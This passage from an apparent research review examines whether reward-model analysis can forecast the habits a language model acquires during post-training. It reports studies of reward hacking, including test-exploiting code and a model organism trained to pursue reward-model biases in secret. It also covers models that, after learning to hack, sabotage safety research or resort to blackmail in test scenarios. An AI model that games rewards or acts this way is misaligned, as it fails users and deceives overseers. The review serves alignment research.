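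Averages over the whole dataset can hide important exceptions, so they also grouped pairs whose responses covered similar material. For each cluster of features, they compared the average signal inside a group with the average outside it. This removes dataset-wide tendencies, such as those that arise because chosen responses are usually longer. They formed the groups without using which response had won, since otherwise the comparison would only have reflected how they formed the groups. They kept only effects that had the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

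A second analysis selected the pairs whose prompts most strongly showed some concept and measured which features the chosen responses gained or lost. A dataset-wide analysis might find that raters favour refusals, while this one could show whether they do so only for dangerous requests or also for harmless ones.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the policy with DPO, sampled responses to Dolci prompts before and after, and measured how the activity of each cluster had changed. The predicted and observed changes had an R² of 0.9 in the dataset-wide analysis and 0.58 in the prompt-specific one. The researchers suggest the second figure is lower because many prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the policy noticeably.

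An R² of 0.9 is impressive for a forecast made without training, and the method covers hundreds of clusters that nobody had to think of beforehand. But the test was favourable, because the same SAE measured both the prediction and the outcome, and the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts. The predicted sizes could also be wrong, since a high R² shows only that the predicted and actual changes fall close to a straight line. A comparison with predictions from simple counts of words and formatting on the same data would be useful.

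The signal resembles a reward gap more than a sensitivity. This probably helps the forecast, because DPO also reinforces everything in the chosen response. But the responses come from the dataset, so for PPO or GRPO a developer would have to repeat the measurement on the policy's own responses.

Some forecasts concerned behaviours a developer would want to know about. The dataset-wide analysis found groups of pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request, and the policy complied with such requests more often after DPO. The prompt-specific analysis flagged agreement with users' speculative physics, questionable fan fiction, invented links on sensitive topics, and the ability to name the benchmark a question came from. All four increased after DPO.

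### Can the same features stop the change?

If a forecast identifies the cause of a change, removing the cause should prevent the change. Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways of doing this. Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of a concept's score from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

where s measures how strongly the response shows the concept and λ sets the size of the correction. Data filtering removes the tokens or examples that carry the concept. Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the policy's internal state during training, so that the policy has less reason to learn it. Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then drops the request when people use the model.

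As a check, researchers planted traits in 5% of the data, including a habit of mentioning goblins in explanations. All four methods substantially reduced the planted traits, although removing tokens was less reliable for broad traits such as cheerfulness.

Natural habits were harder to separate. Each experiment targeted one of five kinds of formatting, including bold text, tables and emoji, for suppression. Reward shaping and token filtering worked best overall, but suppressing one kind usually suppressed the others. Methods based on SAE features affected the other kinds less, but they also reduced the targeted kind less, perhaps because the SAE had split "bold" into several narrower features and the correction covered only some of them.

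Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Larger values of λ could make the policy safer than it was before DPO.

The interventions had much less effect on the prompt-specific behaviours. The best of them reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for invented links. Bhalla and colleagues removed the questionable fan fiction they could find with text patterns, but DPO still made the policy somewhat more willing to write it. They suspect that other fan fiction in the data reinforced the behaviour. The flagged comparisons were therefore enough to forecast the direction of the change but were not its only cause.

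### Forecasting when cheating takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, ask when, rather than whether, a known bad behaviour will become dominant. They trained language models with GRPO on programming problems whose scoring had a deliberate loophole. The prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but never shows it, so the policy can write its own easy version. A program earns 0.5 points if it compiles and 3 more if it passes either the real tests or the policy's own. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the responses exploit the loophole.

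How often a policy cheats before training doesn't reliably predict how soon it will reach the onset. One policy that cheated more at the start took longer to reach it than another that cheated less. The scoring may be one reason. A successful hack and a correct solution both score 3.5 points, so a hack raises the score only when the policy would otherwise have failed. If the policy's other programs all compile and 90% of them are correct, they average 3.2 points, and a hack gains 0.3 over that average. If only 10% are correct, the gain is 2.7. So two policies with the same p in Reflection's equation can have very different values of g.

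SimHack is a simulator that tracks behaviour instead of the network's parameters. For each problem it keeps three probabilities, that the response will be correct, a hack, or something else. At each step it draws a batch of imaginary responses from these probabilities and updates them:

new probabilities ∝ A · (old probabilities) + C

A and C both depend on the batch. A strengthens or weakens tendencies that the policy already has on a problem, while C adds new ones. In both, training on one problem can affect the others, so a successful hack on one can make hacking more likely on all the others. The actual program applies the update to log-odds and weights each response by its score relative to others for the same problem, as GRPO does.

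Deng and colleagues fitted A and C to 10 training runs of Qwen3-0.6B, all with the same recipe. They then forecast the results for the larger Qwen3-4B under eight recipes that differed in learning rate, problem order, or the number of responses per problem. For each recipe, they compared 100 simulations with 10 real runs.

The median onset in the simulations differed from the real median by an average of 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets across the eight recipes was 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five gave an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. The simulations predicted onset better than the five real runs did because onset varies a lot from run to run, and five runs give only a rough estimate of the median.

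The recipe with the lower learning rate made the average over all eight recipes look slightly better. Both methods had zero error on it, probably because hacking never reached half of the responses. In such cases the scoring counts the final step as the onset, so any forecast of "not during this run" would be exactly right. Over the other seven recipes, the average error was 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs.

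Deng and colleagues then designed several problem orders by hand to delay hacking, used the simulator to forecast the outcome of each, and trained on the four with the best forecasts. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the policies solved slightly more problems honestly before it began. The researchers did not train on the hand-designed orders with worse forecasts, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from choosing with the simulator and how much from the designs. Presenting easy problems first, a common choice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives.

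The forecasts take little compute once the earlier runs exist. The 10 small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and a single run of the larger model takes about 49, so the method saves training time once forecasts have replaced three of the larger runs, not counting the compute used to measure the starting policy. That measurement used 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, about a million in all, but it can be reused for every recipe that starts from the same policy.

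SimHack learns from earlier runs in the same environment, with the same problems and scoring, and doesn't analyse the reward. A developer who changed the reward or replaced the reward model would have no reason to expect the fitted A and C to remain correct. The method also requires a detector for the habit, so it can predict when a known exploit will take over but can't reveal an unknown one.

### What each forecast requires

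All four methods depend on the policy that the developer intends to train, and three of them also need policies from earlier training.

| Method | Inputs | Forecast | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth equation, by Reflection | Scores for a few dozen groups of the policy's responses, a detector for the behaviour, and one finished run | Gain in reward, and the direction and speed of change of a named behaviour | Correlation of 0.79 for reward gains over 318 runs, with no overall figure for behaviours |
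| PoEM, by Hamidieh and colleagues | Several policies trained from the same reference policy, and the new reward's scores on a calibration set | An approximation of the whole trained policy | Median recovery of 78% to 108% of the reward gain for mixtures of reward models, with mixed results for unfamiliar rewards |
| Feature clusters, by Bhalla and colleagues | Preference pairs, and an SAE trained on the starting policy | Change in each cluster's activity after DPO | R² of 0.9 across the dataset and 0.58 for specific kinds of prompt |
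| SimHack, by Deng and colleagues | Ten runs of a smaller model in the same environment, and many labelled responses from the starting policy | The step at which hacking reaches half of all responses | Average error of 11.3% in the median onset, and a rank correlation of 0.85 |

None of the four uses the internals of a reward model. Reflection and Hamidieh et al. use only its scores, and the programming rewards in SimHack don't come from a neural network. The SAE in *Anatomy of Post-Training* comes closest, but it describes the activity of the starting policy, not of a reward model.

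None of them uses sensitivity either. Reflection's g is a rescaled reward gap, so it includes the effects of whatever accompanies the behaviour. An analysis of a reward model could still help a developer choose what to measure. A developer who finds that a reward model favours invented quotations, for example, can count them in the policy's responses and calculate their p and g. For triple spaces, p would be about zero, and the equation would forecast almost no change during a run of ordinary length.

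## Do predictions hold in situations where no reward was given?

Predictions sometimes hold where no reward was given, but the reward doesn't guarantee it. A policy earns reward only on its training prompts, and people then use it on many others. Its behaviour on those other prompts depends on how the network generalises, and two policies that earned the same reward can generalise differently.

### Equal reward, different behaviour

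The training objective is expected reward minus a KL penalty, both averaged over only the training prompts. Two policies that give every response the same probability on those prompts therefore achieve the same value of the objective, whatever they do on other prompts. Even a developer who knew the reward function perfectly, and whose training reached the exact optimum, couldn't tell which of the two policies would result.

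Suppose all the training prompts ask for recipes, and the reward model favours bold text in recipes. One policy might learn to use bold only in recipes, and another to use it everywhere, including in condolence letters. If the reward model were given such letters to score, it might penalise bold heavily, and the reweighting formula would then predict less bold text in them. But the reward model never scored a letter during the policy's training, so that penalty never affected the policy. Applying the formula to a new kind of prompt assumes that the policy generalises from its training prompts in the same way that the reward model generalises from its comparisons.

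### The agent that ran past the coin

In the best-known demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still crossed the level skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

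Reaching the coin and going right earned the same reward on every training level, and the agent learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and their definition excludes agents that merely become incompetent. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns little reward in the new environment, but its paths there are, on average, more probable if it is pursuing some reward function than if it is following an arbitrary policy.

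Goal misgeneralization requires training levels varied enough to teach robust skills, and another goal that correlates with the intended one during training but not afterwards. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn the other goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. These conditions depend on the agent and its environment as well as on the reward.

In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was consistent with a preference for yellow things and with a preference for lines, so no analysis of that reward could have predicted the choice.

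In CoinRun, the agent's two networks also learned different things from the same rewards. The critic, which PPO uses to estimate reward, learned to rely on a location, while the actor, which chooses actions, learned to rely on a direction. Someone who examined only the critic would have misunderstood what the actor was doing.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that runs to the end will hit many coins by accident, and the small difference between the two may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The paper also tests a different learning algorithm, which received the same rewards in training and then kept learning in the new levels without any reward information. In a situation where the standard agent got stuck, the agent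 using this algorithm went back for the coin.

A small change to the training levels prevented most of the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably if 2% of training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. The reward function was the same in all these experiments, so no one could have used a description of it to distinguish the robust agents from the others.

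### A preference for option A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a similar test for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on about 1,270 of them. The reward was mainly for choosing the correct answer and partly for using the right format. One set of policies trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A, and another trained on questions with shuffled options.

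Every reward was accurate. If someone had moved a correct answer from A to B, the reward would have moved with it, so the sensitivity to the letter itself was zero. But A was the correct answer to every training question, so the reward gap between A and the other letters was as large as possible. A developer can correctly predict from this gap that policies will choose A on those questions, but not whether they will do so because they have solved the problem.

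Tests on new mathematics questions with shuffled options showed that many of the policies had clearly learned to choose options by their letter. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and answered 31% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% after training on shuffled options. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time. The larger Qwen models kept most of their accuracy under the same reward, so a forecast that every policy would learn the shortcut would also have been wrong.

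Some policies could still do the mathematics. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one box of juice cost $2 more than another, then chose option A, which was $3. A language model judge flagged this mismatch between reasoning and answer in about 66% of the model's responses, but a stricter numerical check flagged it in only 19%.

The researchers then tried 50 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, on subjects such as biology, logic and management. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A for 77% of them on average, compared with 27% after training on shuffled options. The test is small, but a 50-point difference is too large to be due to chance. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, the largest increases that Mishra and colleagues report come from single runs, so the random seed may affect whether the habit of choosing A carries over.

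The researchers also asked each policy to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. When killing was option A, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it in 84% of samples, up from 4% before training. When they swapped the options, it never chose killing. The policy had therefore learned to prefer option A, not violence, though a developer who saw only the original order might have concluded that it preferred violence. Qwen2.5-3B chose killing in 26% of samples, and most of the larger models almost never did.

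Another 200 training steps with shuffled options undid only part of this. Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A, and two of its runs still chose A for about 84% of the MMLU questions. The preference for A remained on questions that training had never covered, even though the rewards no longer favoured that letter.

### Biases that the reward model didn't have

In the option A experiment, training rewarded the habit in some situations. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) produced habits that training had never rewarded. They gave a model a secret goal to test whether auditors would find it. The goal was to do whatever the model believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it.

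The researchers invented 52 reward model biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to Python code with unidiomatic variable names, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They began by training the language model on synthetic documents, such as news articles, paper abstracts and company memos, that presented the biases as real research findings. They then set aside five biases as a test and trained the model to exploit the other 47, first by imitating example responses and then by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model. This reward model had the 47 biases and neither rewarded nor penalized exploiting the other five. The researchers also removed from the imitation data any conversation in which one of those five could have applied.

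After reading the documents, the model exploited the biases about as often as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which hadn't read them. Training on 47 of the biases then substantially increased its use of those biases and of the five that the researchers had held out.

The model also picked up new biases from its prompts. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with blocks of computer code, and asked about a different article, on solar panels. The model put part of its answer in an unnecessary code block. It exploited biases attributed to reward models more often than biases attributed to other entities, so it wasn't just copying any preference it read about.

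The five held-out biases would be false negatives in a forecast made from the reward model. Edited pairs would have shown that the simulated reward model was not sensitive to them. That result would have been correct, so a larger sample or a more careful edit wouldn't have helped. Information the policy had learned before any reward was given linked the five to the other 47.

The setup is artificial, since the documents stated the biases outright and imitation contributed to the result as well as reinforcement learning. But Marks and colleagues point out that a model that already knows about a reward's systematic errors could learn a goal that refers to the reward itself. A policy might gain that knowledge if its pretraining data includes published research on the biases of real reward models.

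In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using Llama 3.3 70B and the same documents, but with DPO instead of reinforcement learning. They sampled several responses to each prompt, scored each response by how many of the biases it exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring responses with the two lowest. They again held out five biases and removed any data where these applied. After DPO, the model exploited the held-out biases more often too.

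When trained only to imitate the high-scoring responses, the model did not generalise to the held-out biases. The same scoring rule selected the preferred responses for both imitation and DPO, so the spread to new biases depended on the training method. The comparison covers one model, and DPO also learns from the low-scoring responses, which imitation never uses.

### The same reward with different instructions

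The clearest evidence against predicting from the reward alone comes from experiments that change only the wording of the training prompts. In reward hacking, a policy earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to reward hack in coding environments also became misaligned in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. Adding a system prompt during training that described the hacking as acceptable largely prevented this broader misalignment, even though the models still hacked.

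That summary comes from *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. It used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would usually fail. The policy could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into the code, and the prompt included hints about both tricks. In some runs, the prompt also stated that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case".

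They measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor, one from a scenario in which the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system, and one from a scenario in which it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Policies that learned to hack became clearly more misaligned without the extra sentence, but with it they scored about the same as policies that had never learned to hack.

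The reward function was the same with and without the sentence, and the policies learned to exploit it in both cases. An analysis of the reward would have predicted the hacking, but it could not have predicted whether the policy would become more willing to blackmail someone. However, Jose and Stastny note that another replication, on different models, found no measurable benefit from this kind of prompt.

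Two papers from 2025 introduced the technique, called inoculation prompting, for supervised fine-tuning. Their experiments involve no reward, but they allow a stricter comparison because the model learns from the same responses whichever prompt is used. In reinforcement learning, changing the prompt also changes what the policy writes, and therefore which responses training reinforces.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation too. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it after training, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. When they instead added an instruction to use capitals and again removed it after training, the model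 answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

The same approach worked on broader traits. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it express hostility to people in general. When Tan and colleagues included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in training, the model showed much less of this hostility but still learned to write insecure code. Some later prompts, including "You write insecure code", could still bring out the misaligned behaviour.

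Their explanation is that the instruction makes the training responses less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The simplified policy with one logit per response shows why this is plausible. When the model imitates a response it already gives with probability p, training pushes up that response's logit in proportion to 1 − p. If the instruction raises p from 1% to 90%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

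Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, applied the idea to hacked code, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on coding solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. When the training prompts included a suitable instruction to cheat, the model later wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training. The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. For sycophancy, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

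Training can make a model misbehave more even when the training responses contain no misbehavior, if they were generated with a prompt that encouraged it and that encouragement is then removed. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini solved programming problems that each had one incorrect test. The model was told to pass the tests even if that meant cheating. The researchers kept only the honest solutions and fine-tuned the model on them without those instructions. It then cheated more often than before on new problems of the same type.

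Of the reasoning that accompanied the honest solutions, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. A reward based on the final code would have given all of these responses full marks and reinforced that reasoning. The effect of training on this data depends on the model. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after the training, but still more than if the researchers had left the original instructions in.

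### What could fill the gap

A defender of reward analysis could reply that it did well in these experiments on the prompts where training gave rewards, and that it was never meant to cover every situation. The CoinRun agent reached the coin on its training levels, policies chose A when A was correct, and programming policies exploited the loopholes almost every time. If most user requests resemble the training prompts, forecasts for those prompts are useful. A developer can also widen the training set, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in a few levels.

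It can be hard to tell which prompts count as similar, though, since mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models spread beyond the personality whose reward favoured them. Predictions may also fail on similarly worded prompts if the policy takes its training into account. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* cites evidence that models sometimes adjust their behaviour according to how it will affect later checkpoints, which in some cases they describe as future versions of themselves.

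Predicting how the policy will behave on prompts where no reward was given requires information about what the policy itself associates with the rewarded behaviour. Researchers can measure some of this before training. Wichers and colleagues tested how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour in the starting model, then compared this with how well the instruction worked as an inoculation. The correlations were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four cases. The test failed in a fifth case, where the starting model had not learned to follow instructions and none of the candidate instructions had any effect on it.

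Tan and colleagues changed the associations directly by training a model to write in capitals when its prompt named it Alice and in Spanish when its prompt named it Bob. After this training, prompts that relied on one of these associations worked as inoculations, which they had not done before. So the same fine-tuning data can have different effects depending on what the model has already learned.

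Asking the policy about its associations is less reliable. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described hacking favourably, defended this view in debates, and approved of its own hacked solutions. Judging by these answers, the model should have learned to hack without becoming misaligned, as it had with the inoculation prompt. But its misalignment scores after reinforcement learning ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for policies that had neither the documents nor the prompt.

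Part of that difference existed before reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail scenario, but the policies trained on the documents still scored higher when the researchers left that scenario out. Other documents, which said that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences, had the intended effect. The model trained on them judged actions this way much more often once it had learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested one model in one environment, so this remains a hypothesis.

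The policy's internal activity might reveal associations that its answers don't. Sheshadri and colleagues looked for SAE features that were active as their trained model began its replies, and found one that was active when the model exploited any of several biases, including needless film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and encouragement to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents that described the biases. A shared feature could explain why training the model to exploit some biases led it to exploit others. But the researchers found the feature after the behaviour had spread, and they did not switch it off to see whether the behaviour would stop. In the original Llama model, the feature was active mostly on chemistry and other technical text, so a developer who found it before training would have had little reason to connect it with film recommendations.

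## What experiments would show that reward-model findings predict policy behaviour?

A convincing experiment would use a reward model to forecast which habits a policy will pick up, train policies against that reward model, and compare the results with the forecasts. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately. No study described so far combines them, repeats the runs enough times to rule out luck, and compares the forecasts with those from methods that take less effort.

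### Choosing features and recording forecasts

The study starts with a reward model trained on real comparisons, with no planted bias, and a fixed list of features. For each starting policy, the researchers measure every feature's prevalence, the reward model's sensitivity to it, and the reward gap. For many features, the sensitivity and the reward gap will have the same sign, so a correct forecast won't show which of the two predicts the policy's behaviour. The list should therefore include plenty of features for which the signs differ.

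| Kind of feature | Example | Forecast from sensitivity | Forecast from the reward gap and prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded, and common in high-scoring answers | Bold text, in the first invented example | Rises | Rises |
| Rewarded, but absent from the policy's answers | Triple spaces | Rises | No change |
| Not rewarded itself, but accompanies good answers | Bold text that comes with correct answers | No change | Rises |
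| Penalised itself, but accompanies good answers | The word "AI", under the four external reward models that Hahm and colleagues tested | Falls | Rises |
| Neither rewarded nor linked to good answers | A choice between two synonyms | No change | No change |

Features that the starting policy never produces allow a particularly clean test. Bhalla and colleagues think post-training almost certainly can't teach a behaviour that the starting policy hardly ever shows, at least not without damaging other abilities. When they planted traits in their experiments, they therefore rewrote 5% of the fine-tuning responses to show the trait before preference training began. Researchers could do the same with triple spaces, then compare a starting policy that never writes them with one that sometimes does. The reward model would be equally sensitive to triple spaces in both cases, but researchers would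 predict an increase only in the policy that already writes them sometimes.

The features in the last row show how much the policy's habits drift for reasons unrelated to the reward. Without them, the study couldn't estimate how often an analysis raises false alarms.

Before training, the researchers record the direction and size of the change they predict in each feature, with a range for its final value. For example, they might forecast that bold text will rise from 30% to 55%, with an 80% chance of ending between 40% and 70%. They also record how they will detect each feature, when they will measure it, and the smallest change they will count. The detector should be independent of the tool used to make the forecast.

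It matters that predictions are made before the results are known, because it is easy to find a pattern in results that already exist. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (2026), a study of planning in simulated control tasks, found a correlation of 0.82 between a measure called model gain and the improvement in performance across its first 28 trained models. The researchers then fixed their predictions and tested 24 new models, where the correlation was 0.16, well within the range expected by chance.

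### Training the policies

One possible design has three starting policies, two reward models, two values of β and five random seeds for each combination, for a total of 60 training runs. The starting policies should differ in how often they use the listed features, so that the same reward model leads to different forecasts. The values of β should be far enough apart to matter, as in the earlier example of a penalty on bold text. If the researchers use GRPO, they also need to record the spread of scores within each group.

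Sixty runs are feasible with small models. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU-hours for 325 runs on models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, an average of 28 per run. At that rate, 60 runs would take about 1,700 GPU-hours, although a large reward model would add to this. The results might not carry over to frontier models, but it would be hard to trust a method there if it had already failed on small models.

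Experiments need to repeat training with several seeds because two runs with otherwise identical settings can end differently. Suppose the final prevalence of bold text has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between seeds. With five runs in each of two conditions, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 12 points. With ten runs in each, they would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points. Sampling more answers from each policy measures that policy more precisely but doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

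The researchers then measure prevalence separately on new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts and on kinds that training never included. If the training prompts all ask for recipes, the other set might ask for legal advice and condolence letters. Each set needs its own forecast, because pooling them could hide that a method works well for recipes but fails everywhere else.

### Baselines to beat

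Interpretability work adds nothing to an accurate forecast if a simpler method would have been just as accurate. The simplest baseline uses only each feature's starting prevalence. For example, one could forecast that features near 50% will change most, very rare ones will stay rare, and common ones will become more common.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) tested a similar baseline for mathematics, comparing eighteen trained versions of two small language models on problems that the untrained versions rarely solved. An untrained model's solve rate on a problem correlated with the average improvement on that problem at only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other. The prevalence of a stylistic feature before training might better predict how that feature changes, but nobody seems to have tested this in the same way.

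The reward gap on the policy's own responses is a stronger baseline. It requires only some sampling and scoring, and Reflection has used a rescaled version of it to forecast the direction of several misbehaviours. Another is best-of-N, in which researchers count how often each feature appears in, say, the best of 16 responses to each prompt, although this predicts rare features poorly.

A language model could also guess the direction and size of each change from a list of the features, their starting prevalence and a description of the reward model. For mathematics, Duan had a language model label problems by topic, number of steps and other properties, but these surface descriptions explained only about 2% of what was predictable about the improvements. The guess might be good for style, because it's widely known that chatbots write more and use more formatting after preference training.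 The language model's training data may also include published studies of the reward model, so a newly trained reward model would make a fairer test.

Duan's results suggest that the improvements in one existing trained model may be the hardest baseline to beat. They predicted the improvements in a new run with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34 for the two starting models, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for a combination of all the signals available without training. This held even though the existing models came from other groups, which used different data and methods. However, the improvements had a correlation of only 0.25 between the two starting models, so which problems improve depends heavily on the starting model.

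A useful baseline is a policy trained from the same starting point against a different reward model. If the changes in that policy, such as more bold text or flattery, predict how a policy trained on the new reward model will change as well as an analysis of the new reward model does, the analysis has revealed nothing specific to that reward model. This could well happen, since the policies that Hamidieh and colleagues trained on ten diverse reward models changed in similar ways.

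To measure what interpretability adds, the researchers can fit

observed change = a + b · (baseline forecast) + c · (interpretability forecast)

on some groups of features and use the result to predict the others. They then repeat this without the last term. Interpretability has helped only if including it makes the predictions for the left-out features more accurate. It has some chance of doing so at small β, where sensitivity can outweigh the features that accompany it. Findings from inside the network should first pass a causal test on the reward model itself, which the attributions that Nadaf calculated did not.

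### Editing the reward model and retraining

An accurate forecast doesn't prove that the reward model's response to the feature caused the policy to change. To test this, researchers alter that response, train again from the same starting policy with the same settings, and compare the two sets of trained policies. They also record a forecast of how the two sets will differ.

Fein and colleagues edited reward models by removing a feature's direction p, of length 1, from the internal state h that the scalar head reads. With w as the head's weights, each score changes by

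−(p · h) · (w · p)

so the edit affects a response only if its internal state has some component along p and the scalar head uses that direction.

Removing a direction may also change scores in ways unrelated to the feature. Researchers should therefore train a third set of policies against a sham edit, which removes a different direction. Removing this direction should change the scores of the starting policy's responses by about the same amount, but the direction shouldn't track any feature on the list. If bold text spreads less after the real edit than after the sham, the reward model's response to bold is the likely cause. If it spreads equally little after both, general damage to the scores explains the result. For an edit that subtracts a penalty from bold answers, a suitable sham assigns the same penalties at random among the answers to each prompt.

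If bold text spreads as much as before when the policy is retrained with the edited reward model, the edit may have failed, or bold may be spreading because it accompanies better answers. The reward gap under the edited reward model helps distinguish these explanations, and researchers can measure it before retraining.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that edits can also shrink or stretch the scores, which amounts to changing β. The original, edited and sham versions should therefore have the same spread of scores within prompts. Otherwise, the comparison will mix the effect of the edit with the effect of stronger or weaker optimisation.

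Lamparth and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design in the same paper. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a leading Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response, training four policies at each setting. The penalties shortened the responses as intended, but the policies also expressed more confidence and answered fewer of TriviaQA's open-ended questions correctly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

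Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation moving from one bias to another. Part of the rise in confidence might simply be because short answers have less room for caveats. The penalties were round numbers rather than estimates of the reward model's own preference for length, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing a natural bias would remove the matching habit from the policy. Even so, these edits would have looked successful if the experiment had tracked only length.

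The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish an edit that removed a bias from one that moved the policy toward another bias or made it worse overall. This holds even if researchers know the true quality of every response in the set, because the trained policy may write quite different ones. The paper surveys 30 published methods for reducing bias, and none came with the evidence needed to make this distinction. It recommends testing each edit with at least two reference policies, by best-of-N or training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. The study proposed here would therefore measure the full list of features after every edit.

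### Scoring the forecasts

Sign accuracy is the share of features that moved in the forecast direction. It is easy to understand, but 50% isn't always the right baseline. If 32 of 40 features decline, someone who forecast a decline for every feature would be right 80% of the time.

Rank correlation measures how closely the order of the forecast changes matches the order of the actual changes, which is useful to a developer deciding what to fix first. It ignores the size of the changes, so forecasts that are all ten times too large can still have a perfect rank correlation.

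Calibration measures whether the forecast sizes and probabilities are right. Outcomes should fall inside the 80% ranges about 80% of the time, and features with a forecast rise of 20 points should rise by about 20 points on average. A method can do well on one measure and not on another. Deng and colleagues scored forecasts of the 20th percentile of hacking onset, the step by which hacking has taken over in a fifth of runs. Their scoring rule penalises a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early by the same amount. The simulator's error was 7.9%, barely better than the 8.3% from five real runs, but its error in the median onset was less than half that of the five runs.

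No forecast made before training can predict the random differences between runs, so the researchers need to know how well a perfect one could do. Duan calculates this as a noise ceiling. The runs are split into two halves, and r is the correlation between the average changes in one half and in the other. The reliability of the average over all the runs is then

R = 2r / (1 + r)

and the highest correlation a forecast can be expected to reach is √R. If r is 0.6, R is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.87. A forecast with a correlation of 0.6 would then explain 0.36 / 0.75, or 48%, of the predictable variation. In Duan's study the ceilings were about 0.9, and the best signals available before training explained 30% of the predictable variation for one starting model and 24% for the other.

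That study measured every improvement against the same estimate of the starting level, so an error in that estimate made the runs seem to agree more than they did. With separate estimates, the ceilings fell from 0.89 and 0.90 to 0.80 and 0.84. Researchers who forecast habits should therefore use one sample from the starting policy to make the forecast and another to measure the change. They should also score the change rather than the final level. A model that starts out better at a problem tends to finish better at it too, so the same kinds of signal explained 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy, about twice as much as for improvements.

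### How many independent results are there?

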